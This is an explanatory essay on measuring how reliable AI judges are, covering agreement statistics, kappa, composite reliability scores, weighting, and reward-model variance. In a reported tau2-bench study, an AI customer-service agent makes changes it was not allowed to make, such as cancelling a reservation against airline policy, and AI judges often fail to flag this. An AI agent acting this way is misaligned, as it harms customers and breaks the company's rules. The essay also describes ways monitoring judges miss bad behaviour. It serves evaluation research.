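A judge can be highly consistent yet barely more useful than the Constant judge. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations from the tau2-bench benchmark, in which an AI agent deals with an airline passenger or a shopper and can change records in a database. The benchmark scores the agent by comparing its actions and the final database with a reference answer. Im also had GPT-4.1 mini read each transcript, without the reference answer or the company's policy, and decide whether the agent had succeeded.

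The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of conversations but matched the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. The published counts give this table:

| | Benchmark passes | Benchmark fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 1,136 | 929 |
| Judge fails | 17 | 78 |

The judge passed about 96% of conversations. Passing all of them would have matched the benchmark's scoring 53.4% of the time. The judge did less than 3 percentage points better, and its kappa with the benchmark is 0.07. Its self-agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because two random sets of verdicts with that many passes would match about 90% of the time.

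The benchmark's scoring could have been at fault instead, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations without seeing any evaluator's verdict. The benchmark's scoring matched an estimated 82% of their labels on whether the agent had handled the task correctly. The judge matched 58%, barely more than the 57% that always answering "yes" would have matched.

In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent made a change it should not have made. In one, it cancelled a reservation against the airline's policy, and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed all 11 when it read shortened transcripts, 10 when it read the full ones, and all 11 when it also had the policy.

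A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change to the database with whether one had happened. Im used the same comparison to define these 11 cases, so the rule was almost certain to catch them. It also used information from the reference answer that the judge did not have. The rule caught 24 of the 53 conversations in which the annotators thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data.

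### Is discrimination enough?

If agreement can be so misleading, it is tempting to ignore it and look only at how well a judge separates good from bad. The trouble is that two judges can do this about equally well and still give very different verdicts. The Cautious and Sensitive judges have a similar d-prime, the measure of ability that leaves the threshold aside. If their errors are independent given the truth, their verdicts on the 1,000 transcripts will be roughly as follows:

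| | Sensitive flags | Sensitive passes |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious flags | 46 | 13 |
| Cautious passes | 134 | 807 |

They agree on 85.3% of transcripts, but chance alone would produce 78.2%, so kappa is only 0.32.

The difference in threshold is only part of the reason. Two Sensitive judges, which share a threshold, would have a kappa of just 0.39 if their errors were independent. But better-matched errors could not bring the Cautious and Sensitive judges close to full agreement. Even if the Sensitive judge flagged everything the Cautious judge flagged, it would still flag 121 more transcripts, and kappa would be 0.44.

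Rates measured by one judge therefore cannot be compared with rates measured by the other. Suppose one company's model misbehaves in 30% of transcripts, and its Cautious judge flags 15.7%. A second company's model misbehaves in 10%, and its Sensitive judge flags 18%. The first model misbehaves three times as often but has the lower published rate. Unless the companies know each judge's error rates and correct for them, they need to use the same judge.

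Judges set different thresholds in practice. In *BAITBENCH*, kappa between the two judges fell to 0.52 on tasks where the data contained nothing to learn, because the judges disagreed about how good a result could be and still look like noise. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) found that two judges' scores were strongly correlated on two measures but differed in level. The choice of judge affected the absolute scores more than the ranking.

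A single model's threshold can also move a long way when its prompt changes. Im tried a much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the 120 labelled conversations:

| | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden changes caught | 5 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Wrong decisions about changing data caught | 34 of 53 | 51 of 53 |
| Fully correct conversations failed | 11 of 55 | 40 of 55 |

With the policy, Sol caught every forbidden change but also failed most of the good conversations. Im concludes that the policy made the judge stricter but no more discriminating. The last two rows support this, since they imply a d-prime of about 1.2 both with and without the policy. Anyone who looked only at the 11 forbidden changes would have thought the policy had fixed the judge.

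### Radiologists who differ in both skill and threshold

Two evaluators who flag different shares of the same kind of items could differ in threshold, ability or both. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, separated the two for radiologists diagnosing pneumonia, using 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. X-rays go largely to whichever radiologist is available, so each radiologist should see a similar mix of patients.

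The researchers could not count false positives, because it is often impossible to tell whether a patient who received antibiotics really had pneumonia. For each radiologist, they could measure the share of patients diagnosed with pneumonia and the miss rate, which is the number of patients who went home without a diagnosis and then received one within ten days, as a share of all patients.

Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. The 10th and 90th percentiles across radiologists were 8.9% and 12.3% for the diagnosis rate, and 0.2% and 1.8% for the miss rate. If radiologists differed only in threshold, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases, so a radiologist who diagnoses more patients than a colleague and also misses more must be less skilled.

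A second comparison works when the less skilled radiologist diagnoses fewer patients. Suppose radiologist A diagnoses 10% of all patients and misses the disease in another 2%, while B diagnoses 11% and misses it in 0.5%. B catches 1.5 percentage points more true cases but makes only 1 point more diagnoses, so B must have fewer false positives. This method cannot rank the Cautious and Sensitive judges. The Sensitive judge misses 4 points fewer (1% of all transcripts against 5%) but flags 12.1 points more, and a lower threshold alone could explain both differences.

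Chan and colleagues then fitted a model in which each radiologist forms an impression of how likely pneumonia is and diagnoses it when that likelihood exceeds a threshold. The correlation between this impression and the patient's true condition was 0.76 for a radiologist at the 10th percentile of skill and 0.93 for one at the 90th. On average, the radiologists acted as if missing a case were 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnoses and 78% of the variation in outcomes. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, but the finding that radiologists who diagnose more also miss more comes directly from the data.

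Skill and threshold are also connected. When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, a radiologist who is less sure what an X-ray shows has good reason to diagnose more patients. According to Chan and colleagues, making all radiologists diagnose the same share of patients could therefore do harm, while improving their skill would help much more. The same problem could arise with AI judges if a developer raised a weak judge's threshold until its flag rate matched a stronger judge's. The two might agree more often, but the weak judge would miss more bad behaviour.

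### What happens when a scale gets shorter

Researchers can raise agreement without improving anyone's judgement by merging the points of a scale. Suppose two judges rate how bad a chatbot's behaviour is, from 1 to 10, in four transcripts from an old version and four from a new one. A score of 6 or more counts as a flag.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Judge M's scores | 4, 5, 9, 10 | 1, 2, 6, 7 |
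| Judge N's scores | 5, 4, 10, 9 | 2, 1, 7, 6 |
| Average score from either judge | 7 | 4 |
| Flags from either judge | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The judges never give the same score, so their exact agreement is 0%. After their scores are merged into flags, they agree on every flag and kappa is 1. But the flags show no difference between the versions, even though both judges had scored the new version 3 points better on average.

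Merging can never lower exact agreement, because two identical scores stay identical, but it can lower kappa. If one judge scores four transcripts 1, 5, 6 and 10 and another scores them 1, 6, 5 and 10, they agree exactly on half and kappa is 0.33. After merging at the same threshold, they still agree on half, but they would now be expected to agree on half by chance, so kappa is 0.

A change of instructions can have a similar effect. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard v2.0 benchmark. With the usual instructions, which tell the judge to reason first, 21.2% of the outcomes (a win for either model or a tie) changed when Yorke ran the judge again. When the judge gave only its verdict, 5.6% changed, but the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. The judge was therefore more consistent between runs but picked a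 winner less often. Yorke had also removed several other instructions, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

A long scale does not guarantee fine distinctions either. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026), two judges scored 26 answers about research papers on a scale from 1 to 10. Their rank correlation was 0.81 for how well an answer connected findings from different papers, which the instructions defined in terms of things a judge could count. It was 0.04 for how well claims could be traced to their sources, where Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly every answer a score close to 10. With a low pass mark, the judges could have agreed almost perfectly on traceability because almost every answer would have passed. Defining traceability more concretely would probably be a better remedy.

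Pass-or-fail verdicts are still reasonable when someone has to make a pass-or-fail decision. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends reporting them alongside the graded scores.

### Ranking systems

Someone ranking AI systems can accept many wrong verdicts on single items if the errors do not favour one system. But the judge and the test items together must be able to separate the systems. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) proposed measures of this ability in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, which introduced the original Arena-Hard. A judge model compared each system's answers to 500 difficult prompts with those of a fixed baseline.

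The first measure, separability, is the share of pairs of systems whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The second, confident agreement, compares the benchmark with a reference ranking from people's votes on Chatbot Arena. A pair scores 1 if the benchmark and the reference both separate the two systems and put them in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and 0 if either fails to separate them. Confident agreement is the average score over the pairs. The −1 penalty matters because a judge that rewarded length could separate systems clearly but in the wrong order.

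On 20 models from early 2024, the results were:

| | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with human votes | 89.9% | 93.2% |
| Separability | 22.6% | 87.4% |
| Confident agreement | 26.6% | 90.9% |

MT-Bench put the models in nearly the right order but could confidently separate only 43 of the 190 pairs. A developer choosing between two similar models would usually have learned little from it. Arena-Hard's advantage probably comes partly from having more prompts, since MT-Bench has only 160 per model, counting both turns. Confident agreement should not exceed separability if every pair is counted, so Li and colleagues may have left out pairs that the human votes could not separate.

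Later work has examined how stable such rankings are. In Yorke's experiment, running the judge again changed about a fifth of the outcomes but moved the overall score by only about one point. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes mostly cancelled out. The judge was consistent enough to compare these two models but not to label individual prompts. But even one point can matter on a crowded leaderboard. Across three identical runs, one model came 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28.

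A ranking can also stay largely the same when the judge changes. *Before the Action* (2026) repeated its whole evaluation with a second judge, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.92. *JudgeArena* (2026), a software package that runs Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and several other benchmarks, can also estimate Elo ratings, so developers do not have to compare every model with the same baseline.

### Catching rare incidents

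A safety team looking for rare incidents needs each verdict to be right, because errors on different transcripts do not cancel out. High overall agreement is weak evidence that each verdict is right. In *ShellBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday tasks, a judge matched the human consensus on about 90% of decisions. On safety criteria, people confirmed 81 of the judge's 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails. Agreement on these 101 decisions was also 90%, even though about 4 in 10 of the fails were false alarms.

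The three wrong passes could matter more than the seven false alarms. The researchers chose the sample partly by the judge's verdict, so it does not show how common passes and fails normally are. If passes are much more common in normal use than in the sample, the judge would miss far more than three violations for every ten it catches.

For this purpose, disagreement between two judges can even help, because a second judge that always agreed with the first would add nothing. When the Cautious and Sensitive judges make independent errors, about 45 of the 46 transcripts that both flag are actually bad, so a team can deal with those first. At least one judge flags 95 of the 100 bad transcripts, compared with 90 for the Sensitive judge alone, but using both judges also adds about 8 false alarms.

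### Training a model

Developers also use evaluators to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model scores a language model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy, the share of pairs of outputs that it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training with an accurate reward model can still be very slow if the reward model gives similar scores to the outputs the language model is likely to produce. The paper calls the variance of these scores the reward variance.

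Suppose a language model gives three answers to a question equally often:

| | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | | |
| Reward model A | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 |
| Reward model B | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 3 | 0.19 |

Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above average, and the size of the change depends on how far above average it is. Reward model A ranks everything correctly, but training with it changes the language model very slowly. In the simplest version of the training method, average true quality at first rises 40 times as fast with reward model B, despite its mistake.

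Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the reward variance to the power of −1/3, with other factors held fixed. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. This is possible because a reward model can rank the best output first, get every other pair wrong and still push the language model towards the best output.

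The second proof uses a simplified language model, and both proofs assume that training follows the exact gradient, which real training only estimates. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. In some experiments, a reward model with higher variance led to better results than training on the true reward.

Multiplying reward model A's scores by 50 would solve the problem in the table, and developers often put reward models on a common scale for this reason. But rescaling does not help enough if a reward model separates good answers from terrible ones and the language model no longer gives terrible ones. The same reward model can therefore suit one language model and not another, much as a judge's CWS index depends on how varied the items are.

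Accuracy still matters, because high variance also speeds up learning when the scores are wrong. If reward model B had given its top score to the worst answer, the language model would quickly have learned to give that answer. Self-agreement also matters when developers train on a judge's individual verdicts. With the usual instructions in Yorke's experiment, about one training label in five would have depended on which run the developer used.

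## Putting several measures into one reliability score

Developers can use a composite reliability score to choose between judges, set a pass mark, or decide how much weight each judge gets in a panel. To choose a judge, they only need the scores to be in the right order. Pass marks and weights also depend on the size of the scores. For example, multiplying raw agreement by Youden's J gives 0.46 for the Cautious judge and 0.72 for the Sensitive one, and taking the square root gives 0.68 and 0.85. The order is the same, but with a pass mark of 0.5 the Cautious judge fails before the square root is taken and passes after. Its share of the weight in a panel of two also rises from 39% to 44%.

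Judges that behave quite differently can get the same score. On the second scale, a judge that catches 87% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 26% of good ones would get 0.68, the same as the Cautious judge, which catches 50% and wrongly flags 1%. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for people who rank countries, warns that a composite can disguise serious failings and make it harder to see what needs fixing. But one number is easier to interpret than a long list of measures.

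### Can strength on one measure make up for weakness on another?

Composite formulas differ mainly in how much a high value on one measure can offset a low value on another. The table shows the results of five such formulas, each combining raw agreement and J, for the three imaginary judges.

| Formula | Constant | Cautious | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of agreement and J | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
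| Geometric mean: √(agreement × J) | 0 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Minimum of agreement and J | 0 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Ratio: J / (1 − agreement) | 0 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| J of at least 0.4, then ranked by agreement | fails | 1st | 2nd |

In an average, a loss of 0.1 on one measure cancels a gain of 0.1 on the other. Other weighted sums also let one measure make up for the other, but in a different ratio. The Constant judge therefore scores 0.45 from its agreement alone. A judge that catches 60% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 40% of good ones would score only 0.40, even though it has some ability to tell them apart and the Constant judge has none.

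A geometric mean limits this. A zero on either measure makes the whole score zero, and an improvement counts for more on the weaker measure. For the Cautious judge, a small gain in J raises the score 1.9 times as much as an equal gain in agreement, compared with 1.1 times for the Sensitive judge. The OECD handbook compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with one that scores 6 on all of them. Both average 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. In 2010, the United Nations changed its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, from an average to a geometric mean. *Recasting Human Development Measures* (Anand, 2018) calls this arguably the most significant change to measurement in that year's report.

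*CrowdTruth 2.0* (2018) scores each crowdworker by multiplying their agreement with other individual workers by their agreement with the group's combined labels, then gives low-scoring workers less influence. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), a study of spam filtering, cites earlier work in which CrowdTruth's measures identified spammers with an accuracy of 0.88. But both factors measure agreement, so a group made up of copies of the Constant judge would get perfect scores.

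Even a geometric mean cannot reflect a weakness that none of its measures captures. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B was a repeatable but position-biased judge. On MT-Bench, it had a kappa of 0.406 with people and a self-agreement of 0.992, compared with 0.430 and 0.888 for MiniMax M2.7. Combining these two measures puts Qwen ahead, by 0.70 to 0.66 with an average and by 0.63 to 0.62 with a geometric mean, even though MiniMax had little position bias and was much better at picking correct answers on JudgeBench.

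Taking the minimum prevents a strong measure from compensating for a weak one, but it ignores every measure except the weakest. The Cautious judge's score would stay at 0.49 even if its agreement fell from 0.94 to 0.60. A ratio, the form of the CWS index, can allow too much compensation. The Cautious judge gets only 5.9% of transcripts wrong, and dividing by such a small number puts it ahead of the Sensitive judge, even though the Cautious judge's J is much lower.

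Another approach compares judges two at a time and ranks the one that leads on more measures higher. A large lead on one measure cannot outweigh small deficits on two others. With two measures, this often produces a tie, as it would for the Cautious and Sensitive judges. With three or more, the results can form a cycle, with judge A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A.

### Pass marks

A judge that falls below a pass mark on one measure cannot make up for it with high scores on the others, and a judge that scores well above the mark gets no extra credit. The result can depend heavily on where the mark is set. If the required J in the table rose from 0.4 to 0.6, the Cautious judge would fail and the Sensitive judge would win.

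Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, used two tests to assess 54 models that compared answers with a reference answer. In the first, a model's scores had to correlate at 0.80 or higher with the average human score, and 36 models passed. The second test used Cohen's kappa because correlation doesn't detect whether a model is consistently harsher than humans. A model's average kappa with the human raters had to be no more than one standard deviation below the average kappa between humans, and 27 models passed. With a limit of half a standard deviation, 18 models would have passed, and with a limit of 1.96 standard deviations, 33 would have passed.

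The number that pass also depends on the human average. Han and colleagues give it as 0.801, but their published results imply that the test used about 0.78. With 0.801 and the same standard deviation, only about a dozen of the 27 would have passed.

Pass marks are particularly useful for failures that are rare but severe. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) scored AI agents, not judges, on consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their overall score averages the first three. They treat safety as a separate hard constraint because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%.

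If safety did count as a fourth equal part, an agent with 0.99 for safety and 0.84 on each of the other three parts would average 0.8775. It would rank above a perfectly safe agent with 0.83 on each of the other three, which would average 0.8725. A judge that misses one dangerous kind of misbehaviour, as GPT-4.1 mini missed forbidden changes in Im's study, could likewise get a high average.

### The judge profile score

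Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, combined three measures into a "judge profile score". They wanted to know how diffusion language models, which refine a whole block of text over several passes, compare as judges with ordinary models, which write one word after another. They paired three diffusion models with three ordinary ones of similar ability and measured:

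- Human agreement (A): how well the judge's verdicts on 120 pairs of answers match those of five people. The measure is a weighted kappa, in which a tie against a clear preference counts as half a match.
- Self-agreement (P): how often the judge gives the same verdict when it sees the same item twice.
- Robustness (R): how often the judge responds correctly to a change in the input, averaged over nine tests. In eight tests the change is irrelevant, such as a false claim that 90% of people prefer one answer, so the verdict should stay the same. In the ninth, the change makes the better answer worse, so the verdict should change.

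The score is the geometric mean of the three, with a negative A counted as 0:

judge profile score = (A × P × R)^(1/3)

Casu and colleagues chose a geometric mean for the judge profile score because it pulls the score towards zero when any one measure is weak. Suppose a judge gave every answer the same rating and always picked the first answer in a pair. It would have an A of 0, a P of 1 and an R of 0.78, because it would fail only two of the nine tests, the one that swaps the answers and the one that requires a new verdict. The judge profile score gives this useless judge 0, while a plain average would give it 0.59, close to the 0.62 that Claude Haiku 4.5 would get.

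These were the results, with standard errors in brackets:

| Judge | Type | A | P | R | Profile score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma | diffusion | 0.32 (0.04) | 0.969 (0.004) | 0.879 (0.005) | 0.65 (0.03) |
| Gemma 4 26B | ordinary | 0.30 (0.06) | 0.955 (0.006) | 0.877 (0.006) | 0.63 (0.04) |
| Mercury 2 | diffusion | 0.27 (0.06) | 0.931 (0.006) | 0.868 (0.006) | 0.60 (0.04) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | ordinary | 0.30 (0.05) | 0.807 (0.009) | 0.742 (0.008) | 0.57 (0.03) |
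| LLaDA 2.1 Flash | diffusion | 0.22 (0.05) | 0.910 (0.008) | 0.852 (0.007) | 0.56 (0.04) |
| Nemotron 3 Super | ordinary | 0.21 (0.05) | 0.901 (0.008) | 0.840 (0.007) | 0.54 (0.05) |

Apart from Claude Haiku 4.5, the judges rank in the same order on all three measures, so the choice of formula only affects where Haiku ranks among them. It comes third with the minimum, fourth with the geometric mean and last with a plain average.

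Casu and colleagues also tried 2,000 random sets of weights and describe the ranking as robust, because the top two judges never changed and Mercury 2 stayed third in 80% of cases. Changing the weights could not have altered the top two, since DiffusionGemma ranks first and Gemma 4 second on every measure. The test also kept the same formula and did not allow for sampling error.

Sampling error makes several places in the ranking uncertain. The bottom three scores are within 0.03 of one another, and their standard errors are 0.03 to 0.05. Even the gap between first and last place is about 1.9 standard errors, if the errors in the two scores are independent. All six judges were compared with the same human verdicts, so comparing two judges item by item would probably be more precise. The study reports such a comparison only for DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4, whose profile scores did not differ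 significantly.

### Equal exponents, unequal influence

The formula gives the three measures equal exponents, but human agreement affects the ranking most because a measure's influence in a geometric mean depends on the ratio between the judges' values. The highest human agreement is 1.49 times the lowest, which alone would raise the profile score by 14%. The ratios are 1.20 for self-agreement and 1.18 for robustness, which would raise the score by about 6% each. Without Haiku, these two effects shrink to 2.5% and 1.5%, while the effect of human agreement stays at 14%. Human agreement is also the least precise of the three measures and accounts for nearly all the uncertainty in the profile score.

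The measures also have different zero points. A judge that tossed a coin would get an A of about 0, but about 0.5 for self-agreement and robustness. Haiku's self-agreement of 0.807 is therefore less impressive than it looks. If self-agreement and robustness were rescaled so that 0.5 became 0, Haiku's profile score would be 0.45 and it would drop from fourth place to last.

The combined score partly counts self-agreement twice, because a judge that changes its verdicts at random will also change some of them during the robustness tests. Haiku changed its verdict on 19% of items when nothing else had changed, and it responded wrongly in 26% of the robustness comparisons. Much of its apparent sensitivity to irrelevant changes may therefore be randomness. Casu and colleagues ran every judge at temperature 0.7, partly because most of DiffusionGemma's answers were unreadable at 0. Haiku might do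 better on both measures at a lower temperature.

The top of the scale is misleading too. By the same measure, the five people's average agreement with one another was only 0.34. A judge with 0.34 for human agreement and perfect scores on the other two measures would have a profile score of 0.70. DiffusionGemma's 0.65 is close to that, so it is much better than it looks on a scale that runs to 1.

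### The case for reporting a profile

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) argue in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that reliability consists of several properties that one accuracy figure cannot represent. Their audit covers four: whether a judge's verdicts are right, whether they stay the same under irrelevant changes, whether the judges in a panel make independent errors, and whether other people can check the procedure from its records.

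No judge came first on all four of the audit's datasets. GLM-5.1 led on two, and MiniMax M2.7 and mimo-v2-pro led on one each. A judge could also be accurate on one dataset and unstable on another. MiniMax M2.7 was the most accurate judge on the PandaLM dataset, but on the LLMBar dataset it changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

The last two properties are especially hard to include in a score for a single judge. Whether a judge's errors are independent depends on who else is on the panel.

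Missing records can undermine any score. In one of the audit's experiments, pairs of judges debated before giving a final verdict, and accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points. The software entered "A" whenever it could not read a judge's first verdict, and did not record how often this happened. Yang and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate, and a high score on another measure would not have solved that problem.

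The audit's evidence on the first two properties is less of a problem for composites. Among its eight main judges, those with higher accuracy on LLMBar changed fewer verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped (r = −0.96). Combining two measures this strongly correlated loses little information. But this result comes from one dataset and two model families, and there are exceptions elsewhere. In Norman and colleagues' study, for example, DeepSeek V3.2 had the third-highest kappa on MT-Bench but also the third-largest position bias.

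Some researchers already report profiles. Dev and colleagues describe RAND's software, whose main output is a chart for each benchmark showing every judge's result on every test. Norman and colleagues recommend reporting a chance-corrected coefficient, along with position bias and self-agreement over at least three runs, and testing judges on at least two benchmarks. They say a judge with self-agreement above 0.95 should be called reliable only if its position bias is below 0.10. Yang and colleagues would also report how many verdicts the software could read and how strongly panel members' errors are correlated.

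A supporter of composites could reply that a profile only postpones the decision. Anyone who chooses the Sensitive judge over the Cautious one implicitly judges that catching one more bad transcript is worth about two false alarms or more. Writing this trade-off down makes it easier for other people to challenge.

This is a good argument for stating a trade-off, but not for accepting whichever one a convenient formula implies. In the worked example, catching one more bad transcript raises the average of raw agreement and J as much as avoiding about 5.2 false alarms. That ratio comes from the formula and the 10% prevalence, not from the harm a missed incident does or the time a needless investigation takes.

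A developer may not need to make a trade-off. Sampling error aside, DiffusionGemma leads on all three of Casu and colleagues' measures, so anyone who can use it and cares only about those measures can choose it without a formula. Choosing between Mercury 2 and Haiku does require a trade-off, because Haiku agrees slightly better with people but Mercury 2 is much more consistent. The study publishes all three measures beside the profile score, so a reader who disagrees with the score's trade-off can calculate a different one.

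## Choosing and justifying the weights

A weight in a composite score means little until the developer has also chosen a scale for each measure. Suppose a developer scores the three imaginary judges with a weighted sum, where w is the weight on raw agreement:

score = w × agreement + (1 − w) × J

The Sensitive judge's J is 0.31 higher than the Cautious judge's, but its agreement is 0.041 lower. The Sensitive judge therefore gets the higher composite score unless agreement has more than about 88% of the weight.

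Many developers first rescale each measure so that the lowest judge gets 0 and the highest gets 1. Raw agreement only ranged from 0.900 to 0.941 across the three judges, and rescaling stretches that small gap over the whole scale. The Cautious judge now wins as soon as agreement gets more than about 28% of the weight. Other scales give other turning points:

| Scale for both measures | The Cautious judge wins if w is above |
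|---|---|
| As measured | 0.88 |
| 0 for a judge that passes everything, 1 for a perfect judge | 0.43 |
| Standard deviations from the average of the three judges | 0.31 |
| 0 for the lowest of the three judges, 1 for the highest | 0.28 |

With equal weights, the Sensitive judge wins on the first scale and the Cautious judge wins on the other three.

When a scale depends on which judges are in the comparison, adding a judge can also change how the others rank. If the developer adds one that decides by coin toss, with an agreement of 0.50 and a J of 0, the turning point on the last scale rises from 0.28 to 0.81. With equal weights, the Sensitive judge then overtakes the Cautious one, although neither has changed and nobody would use the new judge. The first two scales avoid this because their end points are fixed.

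### Nominal and effective weights

The number in the formula is the nominal weight. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, compare it with how much a measure actually influences the result. One way to express that influence, which psychologists introduced in the 1960s, is the effective weight:

effective weight = covariance of (nominal weight × measure) with the score / variance of the score

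The effective weights add up to 100%. If the developer gives raw agreement and J equal nominal weights without rescaling either measure, agreement has an effective weight of about 1% across the three judges and J has 99%. Rescaling both measures to run from 0 to 1 raises agreement's effective weight to 56%.

Correlations between measures also affect how much each one counts. In an example from Paruolo and colleagues, a university dean averages three scores for each member of staff, covering publications, teaching and administration. If the three are uncorrelated but publications have seven times the variance of the others, publications account for 78% of the variation in the average and the other two for 11% each. (The paper gives 1.6% each, but the shares of uncorrelated parts must add up to 100%.) The dean could fix this by rescaling all three scores to the same variance. But if teaching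 and administration had a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, each would explain 66% of the variation in the average, and publications only 23%. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counted almost three times as much as publications.

Paruolo and colleagues examined six published indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, and often found a large gap between a measure's stated importance and its actual influence. *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) offers software that searches for nominal weights that would give each measure its intended influence. Such weights do not always exist. When a measure influences the score mainly through its correlation with others, changing its own weight may have little effect.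 When measures are negatively correlated, Becker and colleagues advise against combining them. They cite an earlier analysis, which concluded that the developers of the Sustainable Society Index should present such indicators side by side.

However, equal influence is not always desirable. If all the judges on a shortlist have nearly the same agreement, agreement should hardly affect the choice between them, however much the developer cares about it. The ratio of two nominal weights sets how much of one measure makes up for losing one unit of the other. Someone who has thought about this exchange rate should keep it, even if one measure then decides the ranking. Effective weights are most useful for identifying when someone chose 50% and 50% to make both measures matter equally but never looked at the scales.

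### When both measures use the same labels

Raw agreement with the reference labels and J look like two pieces of evidence, but both depend on the same two error rates. Let p be the prevalence and TNR the true-negative rate, the share of good items that the judge passes (1 − FPR). Then:

agreement = p × TPR + (1 − p) × TNR

J = TPR + TNR − 1

In the weighted sum, TPR therefore gets a weight of wp + (1 − w), and TNR gets w(1 − p) + (1 − w). With equal weights (w = 0.5) and a prevalence of 10%, these are 0.55 and 0.95. Since there are nine times as many good transcripts as bad ones, one miss lowers TPR nine times as much as one false alarm lowers TNR. One miss lowers the weighted sum as much as 9 × 0.55 / 0.95 ≈ 5.2 false alarms.

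All that w does is set this price:

| Weight on agreement | Price of a miss in false alarms, at 1% prevalence | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (J alone) | 99 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 5.2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 1 (agreement alone) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When half of the items in a test set are bad, J equals twice the agreement minus 1, so the weight does not affect the ranking. When the prevalence of bad items is 10%, no weight between 0 and 1 can make a miss count more than nine false alarms, so a developer who thinks a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms cannot use this formula to reflect that. Adding Cohen's kappa with the same labels would not help, since kappa also depends only on the two error rates and the prevalence.

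Agreement with peers or with oneself adds information beyond TPR and FPR. For example, two versions of the Sensitive judge could have identical TPRs and FPRs, but one makes the same mistakes every time it reads the transcripts, while the other makes new ones at random on each run. The first would have a self-agreement of 100% and the second only 82%.

Even whether a measure should count for or against a judge can depend on how the developer will use the verdicts. A developer who runs each version of the judge once will get equally accurate verdicts from both. With a majority vote over three runs, the first version's J stays at 0.80, while the second's rises to 0.94 because its random mistakes partly cancel out. A composite that rewards self-agreement would therefore choose the wrong version for a developer who uses majority votes, but the right one for someone who has to give the same answer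 when a user appeals.

### Equal weights and stated importance

Equal weights are a common default. *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) argues that an equally weighted sum of predictors usually predicts an outcome nearly as well as a sum with the best possible weights. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) makes a similar case. Equal weights can even predict new cases better than weights estimated from a small sample, because those estimates are often poor. The argument assumes that the predictors are on a common scale and that each is scored so that higher values predict a higher outcome.

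Equal weighting also works best when the measures rise and fall together. Suppose two measures have the same variance, and one score weights them equally while another weights them 75% and 25%. If the correlation between the measures is 0.8, the two scores correlate at 0.99, so the choice between these weights matters little. If the measures are uncorrelated, the scores correlate at 0.89, and if the measures correlate at −0.5, the scores correlate at only 0.76. Equal weights are therefore hardest to defend when the measures are negatively correlated, which can happen with agreement and J when bad behaviour is rare and the judges differ mainly in threshold, like the Cautious and Sensitive ones.

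With equal weights, a topic's share of the score also depends on how many measures cover it. *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe's Sustainable Development Goal performance* describes an index in which 57 of 166 indicators concern the environment, which gives the environment 34% of the weight. The same happens with robustness in the judge profile score, where eight of the nine tests reward a judge for keeping its verdict.

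Another approach is to ask experts what matters. In budget allocation, each expert divides 100 tokens between the measures. The result is easy to explain, and named people are responsible for the value judgement. But the method relies on the experts understanding the weights in the way the formula uses them. An expert who puts 70 tokens on agreement and 30 on J probably means that agreement matters more. If the measures are left unscaled, the difference in J would still determine whether the Cautious or the Sensitive judge scores higher.

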